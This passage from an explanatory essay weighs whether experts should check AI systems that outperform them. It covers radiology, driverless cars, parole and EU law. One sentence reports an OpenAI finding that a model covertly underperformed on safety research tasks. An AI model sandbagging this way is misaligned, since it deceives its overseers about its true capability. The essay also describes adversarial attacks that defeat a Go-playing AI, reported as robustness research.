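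The trap was hard to remove even once it was known. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2024) tried training the program on hand-built examples of the trap, training it through repeated rounds against new adversaries, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with new versions of the same ring.

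How much this matters outside Go depends on whether anyone has a reason to search for the weakness. People who commit benefit fraud or send spam have one, but patients with a brain haemorrhage aren't trying to fool the software that reads their scans. A comparable flaw in medical software might therefore never cause an error, or might cause one only by chance, once in a million scans.

People have blind spots too, but different ones. Pelrine said that a human would find the danger to the ring quite easy to spot, and any licensed driver can read a ramp-closure sign. These examples suggest that a checker can be useful without being as good as the system. A middling Go player would ruin KataGo's game by overriding its ordinary moves, but could save it by stepping in only when a ring was about to be captured. In the earlier arithmetic, that player has a high catch rate on one rare kind of error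 and can keep the false override rate near zero by leaving everything else alone.

### Problems with the tests

Often the only answer key for a test is the opinion of other experts. If a panel of specialists supplies the answers and is wrong in 5% of cases, a perfect system will score 95%, while a system that copies the panel's mistakes will score 100%. Such a test can show that a system agrees with experts, but it is a poor way to show that the system surpasses them. Comparisons of radiologists with AI have this problem whenever no later operation or scan settles the diagnosis. Outcomes make a better key where they exist, but they may take years to arrive, and the decision itself can prevent anyone from seeing them, as in the bail study.

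The test cases may also differ from the real ones. The cities in Waymo's comparison get no appreciable snow, so its record contains almost no evidence about how people or machines drive in snow. The mismatch can put the expert at a disadvantage. If an experimenter gives a judge only the written file that the algorithm uses, the judge loses the courtroom observations that may give the best judges their advantage, even though the contest looks fair.

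Developers also keep changing their systems after testing them. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from Waymo's accumulated miles. The institute's study, published in July 2026, used data that ended in 2024, and Waymo has driven more than four-fifths of its driverless miles since then. If each update had to be proven afresh, the new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it beat Waymo's human benchmark.

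That seems too strict, because most updates change little and the old record is still some evidence. Waiting also causes harm, which researchers at the think tank RAND have modelled for driverless cars. It would be more workable to test again in the subdomain that the update was meant to change, and freeway construction zones were an obvious candidate after the June recall. Outsiders need data to do even this. The institute's president, David Harkey, says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present federal system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors publish little or none, so outsiders cannot work out how often the competitors' cars crash.

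Some work is hard to score. A program can time how fast code runs, but good researchers disagree about whether a research plan is worth pursuing. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. On new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models now succeed about half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but with less exact evidence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

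A good score also shows only what a system did in the test, and a capable system may not use its full ability on every kind of work. OpenAI (2026) found this with one of its own models in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*.

The argument against having experts check a system's decisions depends on showing that the system is better than they are. That is easiest to prove where answers are easy to verify, as with code that either runs faster or doesn't, but a weaker expert can verify those answers too. Where checking means making the judgement again, it is harder to prove that the expert is weaker. The argument is strongest in tasks like bail and city driving, where people cannot reliably verify a decision when the machine makes it but can count the results afterwards.

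## What happens when experts check systems that outperform them

A weaker expert can improve on a better system by correcting many of its errors while making few of its correct outputs wrong. To test whether experts do this, researchers need to know how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well people do when they see the AI's output and have the final say. Many studies don't measure how well the AI does alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical research, found 87 studies that compared people working alone with people using AI, and 76 of them reported positive results. This suggests that AI helps clinicians, but clinicians using AI may still do worse than the AI alone. Premise 2 (that a check by a weaker expert adds little or does harm) depends on how clinicians using AI compare with the AI alone.

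Even the full comparison gives only the net effect of checking. To separate the catch rate from the false override rate, researchers have to analyze the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong separately. Few do this, although the overall scores sometimes limit the possible values of both rates.

### Averages over many experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, they converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence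 interval −0.39 to −0.07).

When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Combining people and AI lowered performance on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). It seemed to help when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. Someone who checks a scan or an insurance claim is making a decision, and premise 2 concerns AI that is better than its checker, so the case for human checks looks weakest in the situations the argument covers.

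Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with a study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%.

With the hotel reviews, the error rate rose from 27% to 31% after checking. By the formula for the error rate after checking, the participants must have overturned more than 5% of the AI's correct answers even if they caught none of its errors, and about 20% if they caught 40% of its errors. With the birds, the error rate fell from 27% to 10%, so the participants must have caught at least 63% of the AI's errors.

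Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Another, simpler reason may be that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied. Most people give their own opinion some weight, so when the system is better than they are, the combined performance falls between the two.

Experts override AI systems that are right for several reasons. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this pattern in baggage screening, face matching and lung cancer diagnosis, where experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI system 80%. It suggests that people want to contribute something, especially when they are legally responsible for the decision, and feel that approving everything is wrong. They also underestimate the system's accuracy,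 even after seeing the statistics. These tendencies raise the false override rate.

A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found much the same with generative AI, which produces text and images. AI agents did nearly all the work of searching for studies, reading them and extracting the results. By late October 2026 they had covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

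The second figure is less reliable than the number of papers suggests, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. The researchers also audited only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Still, two nearly separate bodies of research point the same way. But both mix experts with students and paid online workers, and both include many arrangements other than checking a finished output.

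### Radiologists and a better algorithm

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 X-rays, used only the image.

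Accuracy in this study meant agreement with the averaged opinion of a panel of five experienced chest specialists. By that measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' own estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the panel's, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked. The researchers calculated that someone who combined the AI's predictions and the radiologists' readings perfectly would outperform 86% of the radiologists, but the radiologists did not achieve this gain over the AI alone.

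The average effect was about zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it gave a middling probability. The predictions also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and made those who would already have been confident that the condition was absent less accurate.

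To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines the AI's prediction with their own opinion. They measured both in log odds, the logarithm of the odds that the condition is present:

final log odds = *b* × (the AI's evidence) + *d* × (the radiologist's own log odds)

A perfect reasoner would set both weights to 1 and count as "the AI's evidence" only what the prediction adds to what the radiologist already knows. In the model that best fitted the data, *d* was 0.88 and *b* was only 0.26, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. That mistake alone could not make them worse, because even too small a move in the right direction would bring them closer to the truth.

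The harm came from double-counting. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same image they had looked at. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on the X-ray puts the chance at 50%. The AI, which has analysed the same shadow, puts it at 30%. The radiologist should probably lower their estimate. But someone who treats the prediction as separate evidence compares 30% with the 10% for an ordinary patient and takes it as further support for the diagnosis. With the weights above, their estimate rises to about 59%. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

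When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, involving a radiologist who had seen its prediction made the results worse than the AI's alone, as false overrides would. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists who had not seen its prediction did better than it did, so they could have corrected some of its mistakes. Seeing the prediction made them less able to do so.

Agarwal and colleagues then found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, a radiologist should be involved in about half the cases if a missed diagnosis does enough harm, usually without seeing the prediction. The finding supports premise 2 for the usual arrangement, in which the expert looks at the AI's answer and then decides, but it does not show that a radiologist whom the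 AI outperforms has nothing to add.

The usual arrangement might also work better with a different AI. Moehring says in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly weaker model could produce a stronger team if it relied on information the radiologist did not already have, because the radiologist would then count less of the same information twice.

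### Doctors with language models

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the whole chain of reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92% in three runs.

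The trial tested what doctors gain from having access to a model, not how well they check its output, so its scores cannot be split into a catch rate and a false override rate. It also does not show that the doctors saw excellent answers and rejected them. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave the model, while the doctors had to write their own, so many of them may never have seen an answer that would have scored 92%. The doctors also had little experience with the tool. Only eight of the 50 used a language model every week, and 14 had used one once or never.

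In a later study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease, then tried again after seeing a model's proposed diagnoses. Their scores rose significantly, though part of the rise could come from having a second attempt at the same cases. Junior doctors did much worse than consultant haematologists at first, but this difference disappeared once they had all seen the model's suggestions.

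Students can gain even more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a model made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model were right, compared with none of the others.

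These benefits are large, but they are weak evidence that people are good at checking. If novices and specialists reach the same score after seeing a model's suggestions, the most likely explanation is that most of them adopted its answer. A student who could not have named the disease alone has little basis for rejecting a wrong diagnosis. Adopting a better system's answer is sensible, as premise 2 implies.

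How a model presents its advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians with a model's advice on radiology cases did better overall than those without it. But a standard answer raised their accuracy by only 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8), and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0), so neither gain was clearly different from zero. A trial of one format may therefore be weak evidence about a hospital that uses another.

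### Experts who let errors stand

Some experimenters plant errors to measure more directly how often experts catch them. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that had been graded 5 out of 10 but deserved either an 8 or a 2, and asked what grade it deserved. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that an AI had.

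The errors should have been easy to correct, because a list beside the exercise marked each of the five answers as right or wrong. When the grade was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague gave final grades an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.6 points for those who believed it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by an estimated 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

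Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* emphasises the 22%, and quotes Megalokonomou's explanation that people read strictness in an AI as competence. The explanation is plausible but tentative, because the teachers rated the grader's competence only after they had chosen their own grade. The effect of the label is also small compared with the errors that remained under both labels, which show that people don't always check an output properly even when they can. A teacher who left the grade alone would have been 3 points out, and the average teacher was still out by about half that, even with the answers already marked.

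The experiment used no real AI. Every grade was wrong, so it provides no evidence about false overrides. It also asked each teacher about only one exercise, with nothing at stake for a pupil. It is relevant to premise 2 because it shows that the catch rate can be low even without a long, boring shift in which the teachers could become complacent.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested both good and bad AI predictions in intensive care. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past cases and rate how worried they were about each patient. Depending on the condition, participants had no AI, an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency attention, the patient's vital signs with the AI highlighting the relevant ones, or both. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when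 the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding the highlighted signs to the prediction did not significantly change these results.

Without the AI, the participants had easily handled some of the cases on which it failed, so they seemed well suited to checking it. But once they saw a misleading prediction, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Morey and colleagues think this happened because the prediction changed how participants assessed the patient in the first place, not because they were lazy or had decided to leave the work to the AI. If that is right, an employer cannot use experts' performance without the AI to estimate how many of its errors they will catch.

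The researchers chose cases to cover a range of AI performance, so these figures do not measure how well the participants would do on an ordinary ward. If seriously misleading predictions are rare there, the gains on other patients could easily outweigh the losses. Morey and colleagues object to judging a system by such averages, because frequent small benefits can hide a rare catastrophe. They recommend testing people and AI together and reporting results separately for cases where the AI performs well, moderately or badly.

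Warning people that the AI makes mistakes helps them notice errors, but noticing errors is only part of checking. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of warned participants said afterwards that they had detected errors, compared with 82% of the others. In the same experiment, participants who accepted more of the AI's biased advice, and so made more mistakes, tended to find it more helpful. Employers who ask staff whether a tool is useful may therefore get the most favourable answers from those who are worst at checking it.

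### Waymo's test drivers

The clearest contrary case comes from Waymo's early years, when most of its cars still had a trained driver behind the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of this driving around Phoenix. Each time a driver took over in a risky situation, Waymo's engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise. They counted 18 real collisions, including very minor contacts, and 29 more that occurred only in the simulations. By that estimate, the drivers prevented 62% of the collisions that would otherwise have happened.

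Research on vigilance would lead one to expect worse results, since a collision was due only about once every 130,000 miles. But the task had some unusual advantages. Watching the car was the driver's whole job, and drivers could see the danger through the windscreen without having to work out how the software had reached its decision. A needless takeover also usually did no harm, because a competent person then drove the car for a while, whereas a radiologist who overrules a correct reading has made an error. The drivers could therefore act on slight suspicions, which raises the catch rate, without causing many additional crashes.

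The 62% figure calls for some caution because it comes from Waymo's own simulations, which depend on assumptions about what other road users would have done. It also describes an early system that Waymo had not yet shown to be better than a careful driver, so it supports the claim that people can monitor a machine more strongly than the claim that they can improve a superhuman one. Waymo still relies on the method where its cars have recently failed, as in its current freeway testing.

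### When a weaker checker adds something

The experiments support premise 2 when the checker must redo the whole judgement from the same evidence, has already seen the machine's answer, and can change it freely. This was true of people judging hotel reviews and of radiologists reading an X-ray that the AI was confident about. The premise is much weaker when the person has information that the machine lacks, or can step in easily. A weaker expert may then be worth involving in some cases, even though the AI is better on average.

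It is less clear how well these results apply to people who have worked with an AI for years. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in studies where AI outperformed its users had never used an advanced generative system before. It calls for studies in live clinical settings, which researchers have so far done on a large scale in only a few areas, such as mammography screening.

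Practice with AI might help. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who already used language models more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4, while the others gained nothing. But the groups were small, and the interval around the 5 points runs from −7 to 16. The radiologists still double-counted on average, although about 60% of them had worked with AI tools before. They did not learn during the experiment which of their overrides had been mistakes, and checkers may learn little even from long experience without such feedback.

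Laboratory tasks also contain far more errors than a good system makes. The AI in the hotel-review study was wrong 27% of the time, and every grade that the Greek teachers saw was wrong. People who check a far more reliable system will probably catch a smaller share of its errors than these participants did, but they should also trust it more and overrule it less often when it is right. If both rates fall together, checkers gradually come to approve everything. The experiments may therefore exaggerate both the harm and the good that checkers do in routine use.

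To find out which applies to its own staff, a hospital would need to record what the AI proposed before anyone saw it, what the radiologist changed, and what later turned out to be true. Comparing accuracy before and after the check would show the net effect. Sorting the changes by whether the AI had been right would show how often the radiologist corrected its errors and how often they changed a correct reading. The hospital cannot work this out if it keeps only the final report.

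## Purposes of oversight that accuracy does not serve

A hospital that kept such records might find that its radiologists make more correct readings wrong than wrong readings correct. Under premise 3, the radiologists' only job is to catch errors, so the hospital could then stop asking them to check. Critics of the premise reply that someone must be accountable for a decision, that the person affected needs a way to challenge it, or that a machine should never make certain decisions.

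Parole is a good test of these replies. Suppose an algorithm predicts whether a prisoner will commit a serious crime if released, and is more accurate than the parole board for every kind of prisoner. It still makes mistakes, but board members who overrule it usually make the prediction worse. What could a prisoner still reasonably demand?

Pennsylvania's parole board has used machine-learning forecasts, according to Chicago Booth. UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023) describes a study in which prisoners to whom a board had refused parole had very similar predicted risks to those it had released. The board had probably kept many low-risk people in prison and released some high-risk ones. The researchers tested their algorithm partly on 6,784 people who were refused parole and left prison at the end of their maximum sentence. Even so,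 they did not advocate replacing human decision-makers.

### Choosing what counts as a good outcome

Even a very accurate algorithm cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Suppose 1,000 prisoners apply for parole in a year. If the state releases everyone whose risk of committing a serious crime is below 10%, it releases 400 people, and about 20 of them commit one. If it sets the limit at 20%, it releases another 250, and about 38 of those commit one. The stricter limit prevents those 38 people's crimes but keeps about 212 others in prison who would have committed none, and greater accuracy cannot determine whether that is fair.

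Somebody also has to choose what the algorithm predicts. If its developers train it on arrests, it will partly predict where the police patrol.

A legislature can make both choices once, for everyone, and revise them later, so these choices need only system-level oversight. But a parole decision may depend on more than risk. Green (2022) suggests in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments may use machine learning for pure prediction, but not for decisions that balance a prediction against other factors. If the law also requires the board to weigh the prisoner's remorse and the seriousness of the crime, and these factors conflict differently in each case, a person has to weigh them. The algorithm has only estimated the risk, so this person is doing a separate task rather than checking it.

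The score can distort even this part of the work. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and lay people gave risk more weight in simulated decisions when they had a risk score. A board could try to limit the effect by recording its view of the other factors before it sees the score.

### Public authority and the power to stop

Imprisonment is an exercise of public power, and a formula lacks the authority to direct it, however accurate it is, unless an accountable body has approved it. Elected representatives can exercise democratic control over the system as a whole by approving the algorithm, its target and its limit in public. A board member's signature on each case adds little democratic control, because board members are usually unelected.

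Some objections to a system are not about its errors. Green points out that critics of police facial recognition and predictive policing think these tools would be unjust even if they were more accurate, or especially then. Having an officer confirm every match does not address that objection. It can only be addressed by deciding whether to use the tool at all.

There is a reasonable argument for giving officials some discretion in individual cases. Legislators cannot foresee every situation, and agencies earn part of their legitimacy by adapting policy to circumstances, as Green notes. This argument supports letting officials decide exceptional cases, but not having them routinely check ordinary ones.

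The power to stop a system belongs at the same level. A parole algorithm might become unreliable after a change in the drug trade or a faulty software update, and someone who follows the results must be able to suspend it. But suspending it is practical only if people can take over. If the state has dismissed its parole board, or the members have lost practice, prisoners will have to wait for decisions. The state may therefore want people to keep deciding some cases, even if they do so slightly worse than the algorithm.

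### A chance to contest the decision

Calvin Alexander lost his eligibility for parole in Louisiana after an algorithm rated him a moderate risk, ProPublica reported in *An Algorithm Deemed This Nearly Blind 70-Year-Old Prisoner a "Moderate Risk"* (2025). He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges, and had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record.

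American federal law raises a similar problem. *The First Step Act Constitutionalizing Prison Release Policies* argues that a risk algorithm called PATTERN alone determines whether a federal prisoner is eligible for early release under the First Step Act, leaving prison authorities no discretion. The paper asks whether the constitutional right to due process entitles prisoners to show that facts the algorithm missed call for a different result.

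A more accurate algorithm does not remove the need for such a right. It can still misjudge a man whose file contains somebody else's conviction, and he may be the only person who knows about the mistake. He can hardly prove that the prediction is wrong, since nobody can observe what he would have done if released. But he can show that his file is false, that the algorithm left out something important, or that officials applied the wrong rule.

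An appeal also works better than a routine check, because prisoners with a good reason to object are more likely to appeal. In the earlier arithmetic, a checker who caught 40% of errors and spoiled 2% of correct outputs raised the number of errors in 10,000 cases from 100 to 258. Suppose instead that the checker sees only the cases of 300 prisoners who appeal, and that the algorithm wrongly refused 60 of them. The checker corrects 24 of those refusals and wrongly reverses about five of the other 240, so the total number of errors falls from 100 to about 81.

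This depends on who appeals. If every refused prisoner appealed, the reviewer would again face mostly correct decisions and could do more harm than good. Appeals can protect prisoners from unfair refusals, but nobody appeals against their own release, so other people have to track whether the algorithm releases too many dangerous prisoners.

Green doubts that a right to human review after a decision protects people well, because it puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed, many people lack the means or knowledge to use it, and a remedy can take a long time. These are serious problems in a prison, but they are reasons to improve the appeal. The state could show prisoners the facts in their file before the decision, help them correct it, and set a deadline for the review. A prisoner can reasonably demand all of this, and a reviewer with the power to change the result. None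 of it requires a person to check the cases of prisoners who have no complaint.

### Respect for the person judged

Respect for the individual is the strongest reason to involve a human in every case. A risk score groups a prisoner with similar people, but he may feel that the state should judge him for what he has done and who he has become. Green reports the argument that treating an individual justly requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. He also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

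But a parole board generalises too. A member who believes that men with steady jobs rarely reoffend is placing the prisoner in a class, using a cruder statistic than the algorithm does. If the board keeps a harmless man in prison whom the algorithm would have released, it is hard to see how having people make the mistake shows him respect. Green himself accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

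A narrower demand is more convincing, namely that before the state refuses to release a prisoner, someone should listen to him and explain the reasons in terms he can answer. This involves a person in every refusal, but mainly to hear the prisoner, not to make the prediction again.

That person would need some real authority. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital where doctors review treatment plans from a tool called DocBot. If the doctors have no authority to change the plans, their presence may still make patients trust the tool more, but it gives them no better way to contest a plan. A parole hearing would be a similar pretence if the official could only read out the score.

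The state could let the official release a prisoner whom the algorithm would hold, but not hold one whom it would release. Green reports that American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and this rule would prevent parole officials from doing the same. Decisions would still be somewhat less accurate, and future victims of crime would be harmed as a result. The public should decide whether a meaningful hearing is worth that harm, just as it should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

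### Someone answerable, and the moral crumple zone

A person or an institution has to answer for an algorithm's decisions, because an algorithm cannot apologise, resign or explain itself to a court. Having an official sign each decision does not make that official responsible in any useful sense. Sterz and colleagues argue that three of their conditions for effective oversight (causal power, knowledge and self-control) also make a person morally responsible. A board member who signs refusals all day has causal power, since they can decline to sign, but has no way of knowing which refusals are mistakes.

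In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) calls oversight "procedural theater" when an official remains responsible on paper but relies on the machine in practice. This happens especially in offices that reward speed and discourage staff from questioning the output.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

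Suppose a board member signs a release on the parole algorithm's recommendation, and the person released commits a murder. Reporters will find her. She could have prevented the murder only by distrusting a system she knew was more accurate than she was. Distrusting the system becomes harder to justify as it improves, but people will blame her just as much for signing.

Green describes a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The police department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

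The Detroit officers had more control than Elish's term implies. They could have investigated properly, as Green accepts, so they deserve some of the blame. But the chief and the companies, not the officers, had chosen to use a system that was nearly always wrong, and Green argues that they were more responsible for the arrest.

Answerability therefore depends mainly on oversight of the whole system. The official who adopts the parole algorithm should answer for its overall performance, because he or she can examine its record and suspend it. A prisoner also needs an answer about his own case. If he appeals, a reviewer with the file and enough time can give him one.

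### Green's case against required checks

Green extends these points into a general criticism of policies that require people to check government algorithms. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means, fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

He finds two flaws in all three approaches. The first is that people cannot do what the policies require. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a token human. Officials with real discretion tend to use it badly, as bail judges and radiologists did in more recent studies. The policies that require meaningful input never define it. They suggest that officials should understand how the algorithm reached its output, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong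 outputs more.

The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that the promise of a human check reassures the public, so agencies can adopt tools they might otherwise have had to defend or abandon. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court knew about concerns over errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless" of the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that never does is useless.

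Green proposes replacing reliance on human checks with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify in writing its decision to use the algorithm. It must show that the use violates no fundamental right, that the decision does not need too much individual discretion, and that the algorithm has passed rigorous and transparent tests. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must also have evidence from experiments that they can do so. The experiments must test lay people first and then the officials who will do the job. In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the plan before the agency can use the algorithm. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

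Green would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. He warns that too much human involvement could make the algorithm's decisions worse. Zerilli and colleagues agree with him on this, although they start from a different point.

A defender of the existing policies can reply that even when an official misses most errors, a prisoner can still write to that official, and a court can order the official to give reasons. If the state removes the official before it has built anything better, the prisoner loses both protections. Green's own evidence also includes an exception, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the wrong scores their screening tool gave them.

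The reply works for officials who have authority, information and time, but not for those who merely approve decisions, because they preserve only the appearance of an appeal and give the agency someone to blame. Even where it works, it supports a reviewer whom people can reach when they object, and an agency can provide one without having a person check every case. Green insists that simply removing human oversight would be wrong, so his proposal is compatible with keeping such a reviewer.

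Part of Green's criticism does not apply to the parole algorithm in the thought experiment, because most of his examples are bad tools and this one is good. But a board member's signature could still hide a political choice, because people who believe that the board weighs each case may never ask who set the acceptable risk at 10%.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. In-Mind criticises the Act for concentrating on risk and overlooking what else people can provide, such as transparency and a chance to contest a decision. The criticism fits the article's wording, but the article's purpose is wider than accuracy because the risks it covers include those to fundamental rights, which in EU law include human dignity and the right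 to an effective remedy.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. With one exception, the article does not require anyone to approve each output before it takes effect. The Act's explanatory recital, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, refers to decisions about "if, when and how to intervene".

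The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Since lawmakers spelled out a check on every result here, they probably did not intend to require one for other systems.

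Article 14 does not yet bind most of these systems. An amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review reports that it delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts begin on 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

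Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is already in force and is stricter about individual decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

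A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it. Green cites European data protection authorities who say that human involvement must be meaningful and that rubber-stamping does not count. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

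Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, and EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that they would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. An April draft from the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, kept the prohibition. But the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that the draft would also make the contract exception easier to use, because a company could treat an automated decision as necessary even if a person could have made it. The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Parliament had not yet settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 continues to apply.

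Both laws therefore allow a system to decide some cases alone. A bank could let software approve or refuse routine loans if the bank meets the contract exception, gives refused customers a real human review and, once Article 14 applies, has people who monitor the software and can stop it. A government would normally need a law that authorises the automated decisions and protects the people affected.

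Automating parole decisions would face further legal obstacles. Green notes that a separate EU directive puts similar limits on automated decisions by criminal law enforcement agencies. The AI Act also bans systems that use profiling alone to predict whether a person will commit a crime. An algorithm that judged prisoners only by their resemblance to past offenders might be illegal in Europe even if it were always more accurate than the parole board.

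## The opportunity-cost objection in high-stakes work

Oversight duties like the EU's can cause harm if they keep a better system out of use. When software misreads fewer scans than radiologists do, a hospital that waits to adopt it will miss some cancers it could have found. This objection concerns opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that someone gives up. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the same objection to ethics research on driverless cars, namely that anything that slows automation harms the people who die before it arrives. The paper calls this perhaps the strongest argument against such research.

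### Withholding, overruling and watching

The objection combines three complaints, each of which needs its own evidence: organisations withhold a system until it is far better than experts, let people overrule a system that is already better, and spend expert time watching it.

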